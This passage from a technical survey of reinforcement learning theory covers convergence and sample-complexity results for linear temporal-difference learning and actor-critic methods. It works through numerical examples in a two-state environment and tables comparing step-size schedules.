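Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD converges to ω\* with probability one on a single endless trajectory, given suitably shrinking step sizes. This is not obvious, because bootstrapping moves the target whenever the weights move. TD is also not gradient descent on any fixed loss, as Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) point out in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*. If it were, the derivative of its expected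 update would be a symmetric matrix, and it usually is not.

The proof rests on a property of the stationary distribution: if s follows it, so does s′. Let x be the gap V̂\*(s) − V̂(s) and x′ the same gap at s′. Then x and x′ have the same mean square, so E[xx′] is at most E[x²], and

(ω\* − ω)·g(ω) = E[ x(x − γx′) ] ≥ (1−γ) E[x²]

The average update therefore always has a component towards ω\*, and this component is larger when the predictions are further off.

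### How good the fixed point is

V̂\* is generally not the best linear fit ΠV. Write ‖·‖ for root-mean-square size over the states the policy visits. T shrinks the distance between two value functions by a factor of at least γ, again because s and s′ have the same distribution, and Π never increases it. Since V = TV,

‖V̂\* − ΠV‖ = ‖ΠTV̂\* − ΠTV‖ ≤ γ‖V̂\* − V‖

The best fit's error, V − ΠV, is at right angles to everything the features can represent, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖V̂\* − V‖² = ‖V̂\* − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖². Combining the two,

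‖V̂\* − V‖ ≤ 1/√(1−γ²) · ‖ΠV − V‖

At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/√(1−γ²) is about 7.1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof gives 1/(1−γ), which is 100, and they credit V. Papavassiliou with the improvement in a footnote. If the features can represent V exactly, both sides of the bound are zero and TD finds the true values. Chen and Zhao define ε_app as the error of TD's fixed point, while Arda and Eryilmaz define it as the error of the best linear fit.

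The TD solution can be much less accurate than the best linear fit. In the two-state environment with the coin-flip policy, suppose every step gives a reward of 1, so that V is 100 in both states when γ = 0.99. The critic's single feature is 1.1 in Low and 0.9 in High. The best fit has a weight of about 99 and predicts 108.9 and 89.1, with a root-mean-square error of about 10. For TD, E[φr] = 1, E[φ²] = 1.01 and E[φφ′] = 1, so ω\* = 1/(1.01 − 0.99) = 50. TD therefore predicts 55 and 45, with a root-mean-square error of about 50.

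TD moves away from the best fit because the TD error at that point is about −9.9 in Low and +9.9 in High. The feature is larger in Low, so the negative error has a larger effect on the update and the weight falls.

An actor would still do better with the TD critic in this example, because only the difference between the predictions for Low and High can mislead it. The true values are equal, but the best fit's prediction for Low is 19.8 higher than its prediction for High, while the TD critic's is only 10 higher.

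TD(λ) interpolates between one-step TD and Monte Carlo estimation, which fits the critic to the total reward that actually followed each state. It averages targets that use one real reward, two real rewards and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra reward. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. The error factor becomes (1−λγ)/√((1−γ)(1+γ−2λγ)). For the example, with γ = 0.99:

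| λ | Largest possible error factor | Prediction in Low | Prediction in High | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 108.9 | 89.1 | 10.0 |

### Divergence on off-policy data

The convergence proof requires states to appear in the data as often as the evaluated policy visits them. Off-policy data break this condition because they come from a different policy or some other way of choosing states.

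Suppose every reward in the two-state environment is 0, so the true value is 0 in both states and ω = 0 represents it exactly. The feature is 1 in Low and 2 in High, and γ is 0.99. The policy goes up with probability 0.9 from either state, but the training data contain Low and High equally often.

The average next feature is 1.9, so the average target is 1.88ω. In Low, the prediction is ω and the TD error is 0.88ω, so the update pushes ω away from zero by 0.88ω times the step size. In High, the prediction is 2ω and the TD error is −0.12ω, which is multiplied by the feature of 2 to give a push of −0.24ω. If both states appear equally often, the average push is +0.32ω. With a step size of 0.1, the expected weight grows by 3.2% per update, or about 24-fold in 100 updates.

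On the policy's own data, 90% of visits are to High. The average push is 0.1 × 0.88ω − 0.9 × 0.24ω ≈ −0.13ω, so the error shrinks to zero. The off-policy data contain too few visits to High, where updates would lower the critic's prediction, which is too large.

Divergence here takes three ingredients, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- **Off-policy sampling.** With on-policy data, the argument from the previous subsection applies.
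- **Bootstrapping.** A Monte Carlo target would be 0, whatever ω is, and every update would shrink the weight.
- **Function approximation.** With a separate table entry for each state, T shrinks the largest error over all states by a factor of γ, however often each state appears, as long as none drops out of the data.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any fixed sampling distribution over at least two states, there is an environment and a single feature with which TD diverges. The on-policy theorems therefore don't cover critics that learn from transitions collected by earlier versions of the actor. Bhandari and colleagues mention one remedy, gradient TD, which Richard Sutton and others designed in 2009 to mimic gradient descent on a fixed loss.

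### Finite-sample rates

Bhandari and colleagues turned the inequality for the average update into a bound on the error after T steps. They first assume independent transitions from the stationary distribution and features of length at most 1. For critic step sizes β up to (1−γ)/8, one update changes the expected squared distance to ω\* as follows:

E‖ω\* − ω_{t+1}‖² ≤ E‖ω\* − ω_t‖² − β(1−γ) E‖V̂\* − V̂_t‖² + 2β²σ²

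The middle term is the average progress towards ω\*. The last term is noise, where σ² is the mean squared length of the update at ω\*. It is not zero because the update still depends on random individual transitions.

The middle term measures errors in predictions, and the others measure errors in weights. The conversion between them uses μ, the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ], which describes how much the features vary over the data in the direction in which they vary least. The squared prediction error is at least μ times the squared weight error. With one table entry per state, μ is the share of time that the policy spends in its least visited state. If two features are nearly identical, μ is close to zero, because the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them.

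With a constant step size, the initial error shrinks by a factor of 1 − β(1−γ)μ per step, down to a level of at most 2βσ²/((1−γ)μ). Halving the step size halves this level but doubles the time to get there. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the squared weight error falls at a rate of 1/T, and for large T it is at most

8σ² / ((1−γ)²μ²T)

provided that the initial error is not too large. Bhandari and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't involve μ at all. It uses a step size of 1/√T and averages the weights over the whole run:

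E‖V̂\* − V̂_avg‖² ≤ (‖ω\* − ω₀‖² + 2σ²) / ((1−γ)√T)

For a table of 100 equally visited states, μ is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, σ² = 1 and an initial squared distance of 1, the 1/T bound is 8 × 10⁸/T and the 1/√T bound is 300/√T. After a billion steps, these are 0.8 and 0.0095, respectively. The 1/T bound becomes smaller only after about seven trillion steps. The 1/t step-size schedule also requires knowing μ in advance.

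### Transitions from one trajectory

On a single trajectory, the current weights and the current state both depend on recent transitions. The average update given the current weights is no longer g(ω), so the updates are biased as well as noisy. Bhandari and colleagues bound this bias by looking back τ steps, where τ is the mixing time. The current state is nearly independent of the state τ steps earlier, and with small step sizes the weights have barely changed since then. The bias is therefore at most of order βτ.

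In the resulting bounds, τ multiplies the noise term. For the averaged weights, G²(9 + 12τ)/2 replaces 2σ², where G is an upper limit on the length of any update. Roughly τ consecutive transitions are therefore as informative as one independent sample. Here τ is the number of steps the chain needs to come within 1/√T of its stationary distribution, and this precision adds only a factor of log T.

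The proof needs the limit G, so the algorithm projects the weights back into a ball of fixed radius after every step, like the online actor-critic that Wu and colleagues analysed. The ball has to be large enough to contain ω\*. According to *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024), later work proved mean-square bounds for such data without the projection.

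Correlation between samples can also change what the algorithm converges to. With independent samples and a constant step size, the average of the weights converges to the correct solution. Bhandari and colleagues cite an example by Györfi and Walk in which correlated samples make the average of a similar linear algorithm converge to the wrong limit for any constant step size.

### Dependent features

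If one feature duplicates another, μ is zero and every bound that divides by it is infinite. Duplicates are hard to rule out when features are added during training. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) proves the first mean-square convergence rates for linear TD(λ) that assume nothing about the features. The result holds for the unmodified algorithm, without projection, on data from a single trajectory.

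With dependent features, many sets of weights solve the fixed-point equation, but in the discounted setting they all give the same predictions. Xie and colleagues therefore track the distance from the current weights to the nearest solution. With step sizes proportional to 1/(t+t₀)^ξ, where 0.5 < ξ ≤ 1, the expected squared distance shrinks like (log t)/t^(2ξ−1) if the step-size constants are large enough. At ξ = 1, this matches the 1/T rate for independent features up to a log factor.

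They prove a similar rate for average reward, where the solutions can also differ by a harmless constant added to every state's value. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it shows that duplicate features don't prevent convergence, but not how many samples a particular set of features needs. When two features are nearly but not exactly the same, μ is still tiny and the 1/T bound of Bhandari and colleagues is still very large.

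### Upper and lower bounds in the average-reward setting

Arda and Eryilmaz give the sharpest count for a linear critic of Q under average reward. With d features and a mixing time t_mix, their critic comes within a root-mean-square distance ε of the best linear fit after about

d · t_mix³ / ε²

transitions of a single trajectory, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error costs four times as many transitions, and doubling the mixing time costs eight times as many.

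This critic doesn't use TD. It runs the trajectory for a few mixing times so that the current state is almost a fresh draw from the stationary distribution, then records the state, the action and the rewards over a few more mixing times. The label for that state-action pair is the total reward in the first half of this recorded stretch minus the total in the second half. The first half includes the effect of the starting state and action. That effect has faded by the second half, so the second total estimates what the policy earns on average over the same number of steps. Subtracting the average reward of the whole stretch from each reward in it would fail, because the differences would always sum to zero.

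Stochastic gradient descent then fits the weights to these labels, and the algorithm averages the second half of its iterates. To make a bad result unlikely, it repeats the whole fit several times and keeps the one closest to a majority of the others. The factors in the bound come from these steps:

- **d** is the number of weights, each of which adds its own share of noise to the predictions.
- **t_mix²** is the variance of a label. Rewards within one mixing time can all be high together or low together, so their sum can be off by an amount of order t_mix.
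- **1/ε²** is the usual cost of averaging out noise.
- **The remaining t_mix** is the number of transitions needed to produce one label.

The upper bound also includes the term t_mix(L²/μ)(1 + ε_app²/ε²), where L is the largest feature length. The smallest eigenvalue, μ, appears only in this term and not in the leading one, unlike in the 1/T bound for TD.

To show that the leading term is unavoidable, Arda and Eryilmaz construct an environment with d pairs of states. One state in each pair gives a reward of 1 and its partner gives 0. At each step the agent jumps to a random state with a small probability p. Otherwise it moves to the partner state with probability q and stays with probability 1−q. The mixing time is of order 1/p. In each pair, q is either p or slightly more, and the algorithm must determine which.

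The value of the rewarding state, relative to the average, is 1/(2p + 4q(1−p)). When p and q are small and similar, a change in q changes this value by order 1/p² times as much. Estimating the value to within ε therefore requires knowing q to within about p²ε. After n visits to a pair, the estimate of q has a standard error of about √(p/n), so n must be of order 1/(p³ε²), which is t_mix³/ε². Each of the d pairs needs this many visits.

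With p = 0.01, for example, the values are about ±17. Estimating them to within 0.1 requires knowing q to within about 0.00009, which takes over a million visits to each pair. With 100 pairs, that is more than a hundred million transitions. Every algorithm needs this many, even one that can choose which state to sample next.

The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, when ε_app ≤ ε ≤ t_mix√(dμ)/L. The condition ε_app ≤ ε keeps the features' misfit from adding more noise than the bound allows for. The upper limit on ε makes the target precise enough for the d·t_mix³/ε² term to outweigh the term with L²/μ. When ε_app is larger than ε, the upper bound can be larger than the lower bound, and the number of samples needed is unknown.

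An accurate critic needs a number of samples that grows with the cube of the mixing time t_mix, but finding a good policy doesn't always require an accurate critic. For a table with |𝒮| states and |𝒜| actions, Arda and Eryilmaz prove matching upper and lower bounds of order (|𝒮|t_mix³ + |𝒮||𝒜|t_mix²)/ε² for the critic. They contrast this with a planning method by Shengbo Wang, Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn, which estimates a model of the environment instead of training a critic and finds a policy within ε of the best using order |𝒮||𝒜|t_mix/ε² samples.

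### TD or Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo estimation converges to a lower root-mean-square error than TD, and its targets don't depend on the critic's predictions, but they are noisier. If each reward carries independent noise with variance 1, the noise in the discounted return has variance 1/(1−γ²), about 50 at γ = 0.99. A one-step TD target contains the noise of only one reward, plus the variation in V̂(s′). At γ = 0.99, each Monte Carlo target also needs hundreds of further transitions before the rest of the return is negligible, while TD can update after every transition.

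TD can lose this advantage because its pull towards the fixed point is weaker. Fitting to full returns gives an average pull of E[x²], whereas TD gives E[x²] − γE[xx′], which depends on how similar the critic's errors are in successive states. In the two-state environment, with feature −1 in Low and +1 in High, successive states are independent under the coin-flip policy. E[xx′] is then zero, so TD gets the full pull with much less noise. If the policy instead stays in the same state with probability 0.99, E[xx′] is 0.98E[x²], and the pull falls to 3% of its full value. TD therefore does best when the environment mixes quickly relative to the horizon.

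Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that values of λ below 1 often speed up learning considerably in experiments, even though their error bound is smallest at λ = 1. They suggested starting with a small λ and raising it towards 1 during training, but added that others had recommended the opposite.

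## What was proved for unlimited data?

The TD results in the previous section hold for a fixed policy. The first asymptotic convergence theorems for actor-critic methods extended these results to a changing policy by requiring it to change more and more slowly.

### Two clocks

With α_t and β_t as the step sizes of the actor and critic, Konda and Tsitsiklis require

Σα_t = Σβ_t = ∞,  Σα_t² < ∞,  Σβ_t² < ∞,  Σ(α_t/β_t)^d < ∞ for some d > 0

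The infinite sums let the parameters travel any distance from their starting point. The finite sums of squares limit the total noise, so that it eventually dies out. The condition on the ratio makes the actor's step size shrink relative to the critic's at more than a minimal rate. For example, α = 1/t for the actor and β = t^(−2/3) for the critic satisfy all these conditions.

Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms*, lay out the standard argument, which replaces the noisy updates with differential equations. If g(ω,θ) is the critic's average update, then adding β_t·g to ω at each step is Euler's method for solving dω/dτ = g(ω,θ), and every update advances the time τ by β_t. The noise averages out because more and more small updates fit into one unit of time. The actor has a clock of its own, which advances by α_t. With the step sizes above, the critic's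 clock reads about 300 after a million steps and the actor's about 14. Over the next million steps, the critic's clock advances by 78 and the actor's by 0.7. The argument then has three steps:

1. On the critic's clock, the actor's speed is proportional to α/β, which tends to zero. The critic therefore behaves as if θ were frozen, and TD learning takes it to ω\*(θ), the weights at which it would settle for that policy.
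2. On the actor's clock, the critic has ever more time to converge between noticeable changes in the policy, so it stays close to ω\*(θ_t).
3. Substituting ω\*(θ) into the actor's update leaves a differential equation in θ alone. If the converged critic gives the true gradient, J rises along every solution until the gradient is zero.

Konda and Tsitsiklis use the same separation, but for the actor they add up the gains in J directly. Each time the actor's step sizes add up to a fixed amount, J rises roughly in proportion to the squared gradient norm, apart from errors that vanish. If the gradient norm stayed above some positive number, J would rise without limit, which is impossible because J is bounded.

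This argument shows that the gradient keeps returning to near zero, but not that it stays there. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis state that the gradient converges to zero if θ also stays bounded. In the two-state environment the best policy has θ = ∞, so an actor that heads towards it breaks this condition. Bhatnagar and colleagues instead project θ back into a fixed region after each update. This barely restricts the policy in the two-state environment, since with a limit of 10 on θ the actor can still go up with probability 0.99995.

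These results don't bound how fast the actor converges. Suppose the gap to a stationary point shrinks like e^(−cτ), where τ is time in the actor's equation. With step size α = 1/t, τ is about log t after t steps, so the gap shrinks like t^(−c). Reducing the gap tenfold then takes ten times as many steps if c = 1 and ten billion times as many if c = 0.1, but the theorem's conclusion is the same in both cases.

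The conditions also rule out some good schedules. Wu and colleagues chose β = t^(−2/5) for their finite-sample bound, and the sum of its squares is infinite. Their theorem allows this schedule because it only shows that the expected error shrinks, not that every run converges.

In *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Guin and Bhatnagar (2025) prove theorems of this kind for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal state. In one of their example schedules, the critic's step size is only about 14 times the actor's after a million steps. For tabular policies and critics, they also prove convergence when the actor learns faster than the critic. The actor then nearly maximizes the current critic's estimates before the critic changes much. This resembles value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best one-step look-ahead.

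### Compatible features

Step 3 requires the converged critic to give the true gradient. Konda and Tsitsiklis, and independently Sutton and colleagues, found a way to guarantee this even when the critic can't represent Q. The gradient is E[Qψ], where ψ(s,a) = ∇log π(a|s) has one component per actor parameter. It depends on Q only through the average product of Q with each component of ψ, so the critic only has to get those averages right.

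Let the critic be Q̂ = w·ψ, with features that are called compatible because they come from the actor, and choose w to minimize E[(Q − w·ψ)²]. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

E[ (Q − w·ψ) ψ ] = 0,  and so  E[ (w·ψ) ψ ] = E[ Qψ ] = ∇J

The critic's remaining error is at right angles to every component of ψ, so it has no effect on the gradient.

For example, suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, which a coin flip picks at every step. Pressing a button earns 3 in the first room and 1 in the second, and not pressing it earns 0. The actor has a single parameter θ and presses with the same probability p in both rooms. At p = 0.5, ψ is 0.5 for pressing and −0.5 for not pressing, and the best fit is w = 2. The critic rates pressing 2 higher than not pressing in both rooms, though the true differences are 3 and 1. The gradient computed from the critic is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5,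 which equals the derivative of J = 2p with respect to θ. The critic misses only the difference between the rooms, which doesn't affect the gradient because this actor can't act differently in each room.

Konda and Tsitsiklis allow the critic to have more features than these, as long as weighted sums of its features can produce every component of ψ.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

The argument holds only if w is the best fit to Q, and a bootstrapped critic generally gives a different w. Because ψ averages to zero over the actions in each state, w·ψ estimates the advantage and contains no information about V. The critic's prediction for the next step is therefore zero on average, so one-step TD learns only the immediate reward.

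If the actor in the two-state environment uses one parameter for both states, then J = p and the gradient under the coin-flip policy is 0.25. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so one-step TD with compatible features converges to w = 0, and the actor's expected update is zero. TD(λ) gives weight λ to the next step's reward, which is the one the action affects, so its gradient is 0.25λ and the bias is 0.25(1−λ).

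Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that the bias is at most C(1−λ) in general. So for any threshold, there is a λ close enough to 1 that the gradient norm drops below it infinitely often. The theorem doesn't give C, so it can't be used to choose λ. They expected a smaller λ to work better in practice because values near 1 add noise.

Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero, but their theorem also leaves out sampling error, because it assumes that w is the exact best fit for every policy along the way. Rearranging the equation above gives w = F⁻¹∇J, where F = E[ψψᵀ], so fitting w to full returns is much the same statistical problem as estimating the gradient directly. Compatible features remove approximation error but not statistical error. According to Konda and Tsitsiklis, the critic helps because it keeps information from earlier episodes, which remains useful while the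 policy changes slowly.

Compatible features also change when the actor does, and they can become nearly useless. With one parameter per state in the two-state environment, the smallest eigenvalue of F is 0.125 under the coin-flip policy. It falls to about one millionth if the policy goes up with probability 0.999 in both states, because ψ is close to zero for the action that the actor almost always takes. Konda and Tsitsiklis assume a positive lower bound on the corresponding eigenvalue across all policies, and suggest adding other features to the critic to avoid the problem.

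When the actor is a neural network, the compatible critic needs one weight for each of the network's parameters. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, study the analogous critic features for networks that output a continuous action. They object that these features depend on the actor's internal structure, which prevents training the critic by ordinary backpropagation. They instead train separate networks for the value, its gradient and the policy, and prove that this method is compatible when the networks consist of linear and rectified linear units.

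### Natural actor-critic

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in θ changes the action probabilities. The natural policy gradient is F⁻¹∇J, which equals w. An actor with a well-fitted compatible critic can therefore add αw to θ and follow the natural gradient without computing F.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove convergence for four algorithms, three of which use natural gradients. Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor uses the critic's estimate of Q, whereas the actor in these algorithms uses the TD error δ from a separate linear critic of V, either directly or to fit w. This avoids the need for λ near 1, but errors in V̂ enter the gradient.

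Let V̄(s) be the expected one-step target that V̂ gives in state s, and d(s) the long-run share of time in s. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that the bias is Σ d(s)∇[V̄(s) − V̂(s)], and that Σ d(s)[V̄(s) − V̂(s)] is zero for every policy. Differentiating the second expression by the product rule gives a simpler form of the first:

bias = − Σ_s [V̄(s) − V̂(s)] ∇d(s)

The gap between the critic's prediction and its target therefore matters only in states that a change of policy would make more or less frequent. For example, in the two-state environment with one shared parameter, a critic might predict 0 everywhere. Under the coin-flip policy, V̄ is then −0.5 in Low and 0.5 in High, while ∇d is −0.25 and 0.25. The resulting bias of −0.25 cancels the whole gradient.

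Because of this bias, the theorems guarantee convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the local maxima of J, and only if the approximation error is small. They don't give the neighbourhood's size in a form that can be calculated before training.

### Actor and critic on one clock

Di Castro and Meir (2010), in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, wanted a model of learning in the brain, where they found it hard to justify two very different timescales within one anatomical structure. Their critic's step size is a constant Γ_ω times the actor's, and the step size for the average-reward estimate is Γ_η times the actor's. They prove that the gradient norm returns infinitely often to a level of at most

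B₁/Γ_ω + B₂/Γ_η + B₃ε_app

where the B's are constants that depend on the environment and the algorithm.

A simple model shows where the first two terms could come from. If the critic's target moves at speed v and the critic closes the gap at rate Γ, the critic lags by v/Γ. A larger Γ reduces the lag but makes the critic noisier. The speed v depends on how fast the actor moves, and the actor slows down as the gradient shrinks. If a proof bounds v only by a constant, a permanent lag remains in its bound. Chen and Zhao's joint analysis ties v to the gradient, so the lag and the gradient can go to zero together.

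Di Castro and Meir describe their bounds as loose and not usable in practice. They compared their method with the ordinary-gradient algorithm of Bhatnagar and colleagues on three randomly generated environments, averaging over 100 runs. Their method improved faster at first in all three, and ended higher in two and lower in one.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of timescales, though. In the environment with 30 states and 4 actions, the two-timescale method's critic step size was 6 to 10 times its actor step size for the first million steps, and 10 times at both the start and the end of that period. The single-timescale method used the larger critic step size for the actor too, so its early lead may simply come from bigger actor steps.

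### Compatible features with finite data

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the compatible-features result into a finite-sample bound. The algorithm updates the actor and critic at every step of a single trajectory, in the average-reward setting. To limit the bias from bootstrapping, the critic uses k-step TD, adding up k observed rewards before using its own prediction. The error this bias causes in the weights shrinks like ρ^k, where ρ < 1 describes how fast the environment mixes, so k only needs to grow like log T. In the two-state example with a shared parameter, k = 2 removes the bias.

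The critic's update combines features from the last k steps, which came from slightly different policies. The proof compares this combination with three others in turn. The first uses the current policy's features throughout, the second also draws actions from the current policy, and the third also starts from that policy's stationary distribution. Each comparison adds a small error because the policy changes slowly and the environment mixes.

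Let G be the average squared gradient norm over T steps, and E the average squared distance between the critic's weights and the ones it is tracking. For suitable step sizes, Wang and colleagues prove two inequalities, where C is a bound on the length of ψ:

E ≤ G/(4C⁴) + small terms,  G ≤ 2C⁴E + small terms

Substituting the first into the second gives G ≤ G/2 + small terms, so G is of order (log T)³/√T. This bound has no term for the critic's approximation error. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared gradient norm falls to ε after order ε⁻² samples. The best earlier results with fixed features have the same rate, but their bounds include an approximation error term.

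For the natural-gradient version, they prove that the best policy reached during training falls short of the optimal reward by at most order T^(−1/3)(log T)³ + √ε_actor. Getting the shortfall within ε of √ε_actor therefore takes order ε⁻³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided that every policy visits the optimal policy's states and actions often enough. The best earlier bound they list for a natural actor-critic that updates the actor and the critic at every step was order ε⁻⁶ samples, and it covered only the tabular case.

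The term ε_actor is the mean squared difference between the true advantage and the best compatible fit w·ψ, for the worst policy in the class. This misfit drops out of the gradient but appears in the global guarantee. Suppose that pressing the button in the second room gives a reward of −1 instead of 1. The best policy with a single parameter always presses and earns 1 per step, while a policy that could act differently in each room would earn 1.5. A better critic can't close this gap, because the actor can't represent the better policy.

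The bounds are still far from practical. If the hidden constant were 1, (log T)³/√T would be 2.6 after a million steps and 0.28 after a billion. The constants also depend on the smallest eigenvalue of F. The formula for how large the weights may grow works only if k is large enough that ρ^k is small compared with that eigenvalue. With ρ = 0.99, an eigenvalue of one millionth and all other constants equal to 1, k has to be about 1,400.

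## How many samples bring the policy gradient close to zero?

The asymptotic theorems show that the gradient keeps returning to near zero, but not how soon it first gets there. Finite-sample theorems bound the number of samples this takes. In this section, ε bounds the squared norm ‖∇J‖², so ε = 0.01 means a gradient of length at most 0.1.

All six analyses compared here use linear critics. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro use a double loop, as do Xu, Wang and Liang (2020) in *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Wu and colleagues use two timescales. Chen, Sun and Yin (2021) use a single timescale in *Closing the Gap*, as do Olshevsky and Gharesifard, and Chen and Zhao.

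| Analysis | Schedule | Data | Samples until ‖∇J‖² ≤ ε, up to the error floor | Particular condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro | Double loop | Independent | ε⁻⁴ | The critic can represent Q exactly |
| Xu and colleagues | Double loop with batches | One trajectory, with restarts | ε⁻² log(1/ε) | Discounted reward |
| Wu and colleagues | Two-timescale | One trajectory | ε⁻²·⁵, up to logs | Average reward |
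| Chen, Sun and Yin | Single-timescale | Independent | ε⁻² | The long-run state distribution changes smoothly with the policy |
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | Single-timescale | Independent | ε⁻² | Finitely many states |
| Chen and Zhao | Single-timescale | One trajectory | ε⁻², up to logs | As for Chen, Sun and Yin; average reward |

The analyses also assume bounded rewards and policies that change smoothly with θ. All but the first assume that TD learning pulls the critic towards its fixed point with some minimum strength, which is a condition on exploration.

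### The inequality for the actor

The proofs share a starting point. Suppose ∇J changes by at most L per unit of distance in θ. Let the actor's average step be α(∇J + b), where b is the bias from the critic, and let G² bound the mean squared length of an update before scaling by α. Then one step raises the expected reward by at least

α‖∇J‖² − α‖∇J‖‖b‖ − α²LG²/2

The product ‖∇J‖‖b‖ is at most half of ‖∇J‖² + ‖b‖². Adding up T steps, and using the fact that J can't rise above its maximum J\*, gives

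average ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2(J\* − J(θ₀))/(αT) + αLG² + average ‖b‖²

A small α increases the first term by slowing the actor, and a large α increases the second by letting in more noise. With α of order 1/√T, both terms shrink like 1/√T. If the critic were perfect and J\* − J(θ₀), L and G were all 1, the right side would be 2.83/√T at the best α, and reaching ε = 0.01 would take about 80,000 steps. This ε⁻² rate is standard for stochastic gradient methods on non-concave functions. It doesn't include the samples needed to make the average of ‖b‖² small.

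### Double loops

The simplest approach is to train a critic for each policy until its squared error is about ε. A linear critic needs on the order of ε⁻¹ samples to reach that error, and the actor makes on the order of ε⁻² updates, so the total is on the order of ε⁻³ samples.

Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro get ε⁻⁴ because their proof replaces ‖∇J‖ in the product ‖∇J‖‖b‖ with a constant upper bound, so the bias b itself has to fall to ε, not just its square. The critic's root-mean-square error falls like 1/√n after n samples, so the last critics need order ε⁻² samples each. If all constants are 1, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 50 million critic samples in total, compared with one million if only the squared bias had to be that small.

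Xu and colleagues reduce the number of samples by another factor of 1/ε because fewer policies need a critic. Their actor averages its gradient estimate over a batch of B transitions, which divides the noise by B. The step size can then stay constant, and the actor needs only order 1/ε updates. Each critic update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so about log(1/ε) updates per policy are enough, with batches of size 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 and with constants of 1, there are 100 actor updates, each using 100 transitions for the actor and about 500 for the critic, or about 60,000 transitions in total.

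The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which raises the total to 600 million transitions at γ = 0.99. Even so, Xu and colleagues present it as the first proof that actor-critic beats plain policy gradient in the discounted setting. The best earlier bound for policy gradient has the same ε⁻² but a factor of 1/(1−γ)⁵, because every value estimate needs a long rollout. At γ = 0.99, that bound is larger by a factor of a million divided by the logarithmic factor in the actor-critic bound.

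That comparison leaves out how hard the critic's problem is. Suppose the average TD update has a component towards ω\* of at least κ times the distance to ω\*. According to Olshevsky and Gharesifard, the result of Xu and colleagues scales like κ⁻³ε⁻². In the discounted setting, κ can be as small as 1−γ times the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix E[φφᵀ], so κ⁻³ may hide another factor of 1/(1−γ)³, which would cancel the whole claimed advantage. The comparison is also between two upper bounds, so it can't show that policy gradient needs more samples.

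Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro also analysed other critics. In the 2019 version of their paper, the number of actor updates for continuous states is ε⁻⁴ with ordinary TD, ε⁻³ with gradient TD and ε⁻²·⁵ with an accelerated form of gradient TD. The exponents double if we count samples instead of updates. In the 2023 version, the rate for ordinary TD depends on the critic's step size, which depends on the features.

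Their experiments show that reducing the gradient norm faster does not always produce a better policy. On a navigation task and the standard pendulum task, the accelerated critic reduced the gradient norm fastest, but the policy it reached earned less reward than the others.

### Balancing two timescales

With a critic that updates alongside the actor, the bias depends on the gap x = ‖ω − ω\*(θ)‖ between the critic's weights and the weights where TD would settle for the current policy. If β is the critic's step size, the expected squared gap after one step is at most

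(1 − 2κβ)x² + 2x · (shift of ω\*) + β² · noise

up to smaller terms. The shift occurs because the actor has moved. Wu and colleagues bound it by a constant times α, since no single actor step is longer than αG. The pull, which is proportional to βx², then balances the shift, which is proportional to αx, when x is proportional to α/β. This is the tracking error, and it vanishes only if α/β does.

Now let α = t^(−σ) and β = t^(−ν). Putting the critic's bound into the actor's inequality leaves three terms that matter:

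1/t^(1−σ) + (log t)/t^ν + 1/t^(2(σ−ν))

They come from the actor's limited speed, the critic's sampling noise and the tracking error. The actor's own noise and the critic's initial error shrink faster. The slowest of the three terms sets the rate, so the best choice makes the exponents equal:

1 − σ = ν = 2(σ − ν)

The first equation gives σ = 1 − ν. Substituting this into the second gives ν = 2 − 4ν, so ν = 2/5 and σ = 3/5. All three terms then shrink like T^(−2/5), apart from the logarithm, and reaching ε takes T of order ε^(−5/2). Other choices are worse:

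| σ | ν | Exponent for actor speed | Exponent for critic noise | Exponent for tracking | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | ε⁻³ |
| 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | ε⁻²·⁵ |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ε⁻⁴ |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No guarantee |

The last row is the single-timescale schedule. The actor and critic both use their ideal step sizes, but the tracking term never shrinks, so this proof gives no useful bound.

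Wu and colleagues noted that their algorithm would match policy gradient's ε⁻² sample complexity if the critic's squared error shrank at a rate of 1/√t, and suggested that better critic updates than plain TD might achieve this. Chen and Zhao later reached ε⁻², up to logarithmic factors, by changing the step sizes and the proof while keeping the same textbook algorithm with plain TD.

### The small-gain argument

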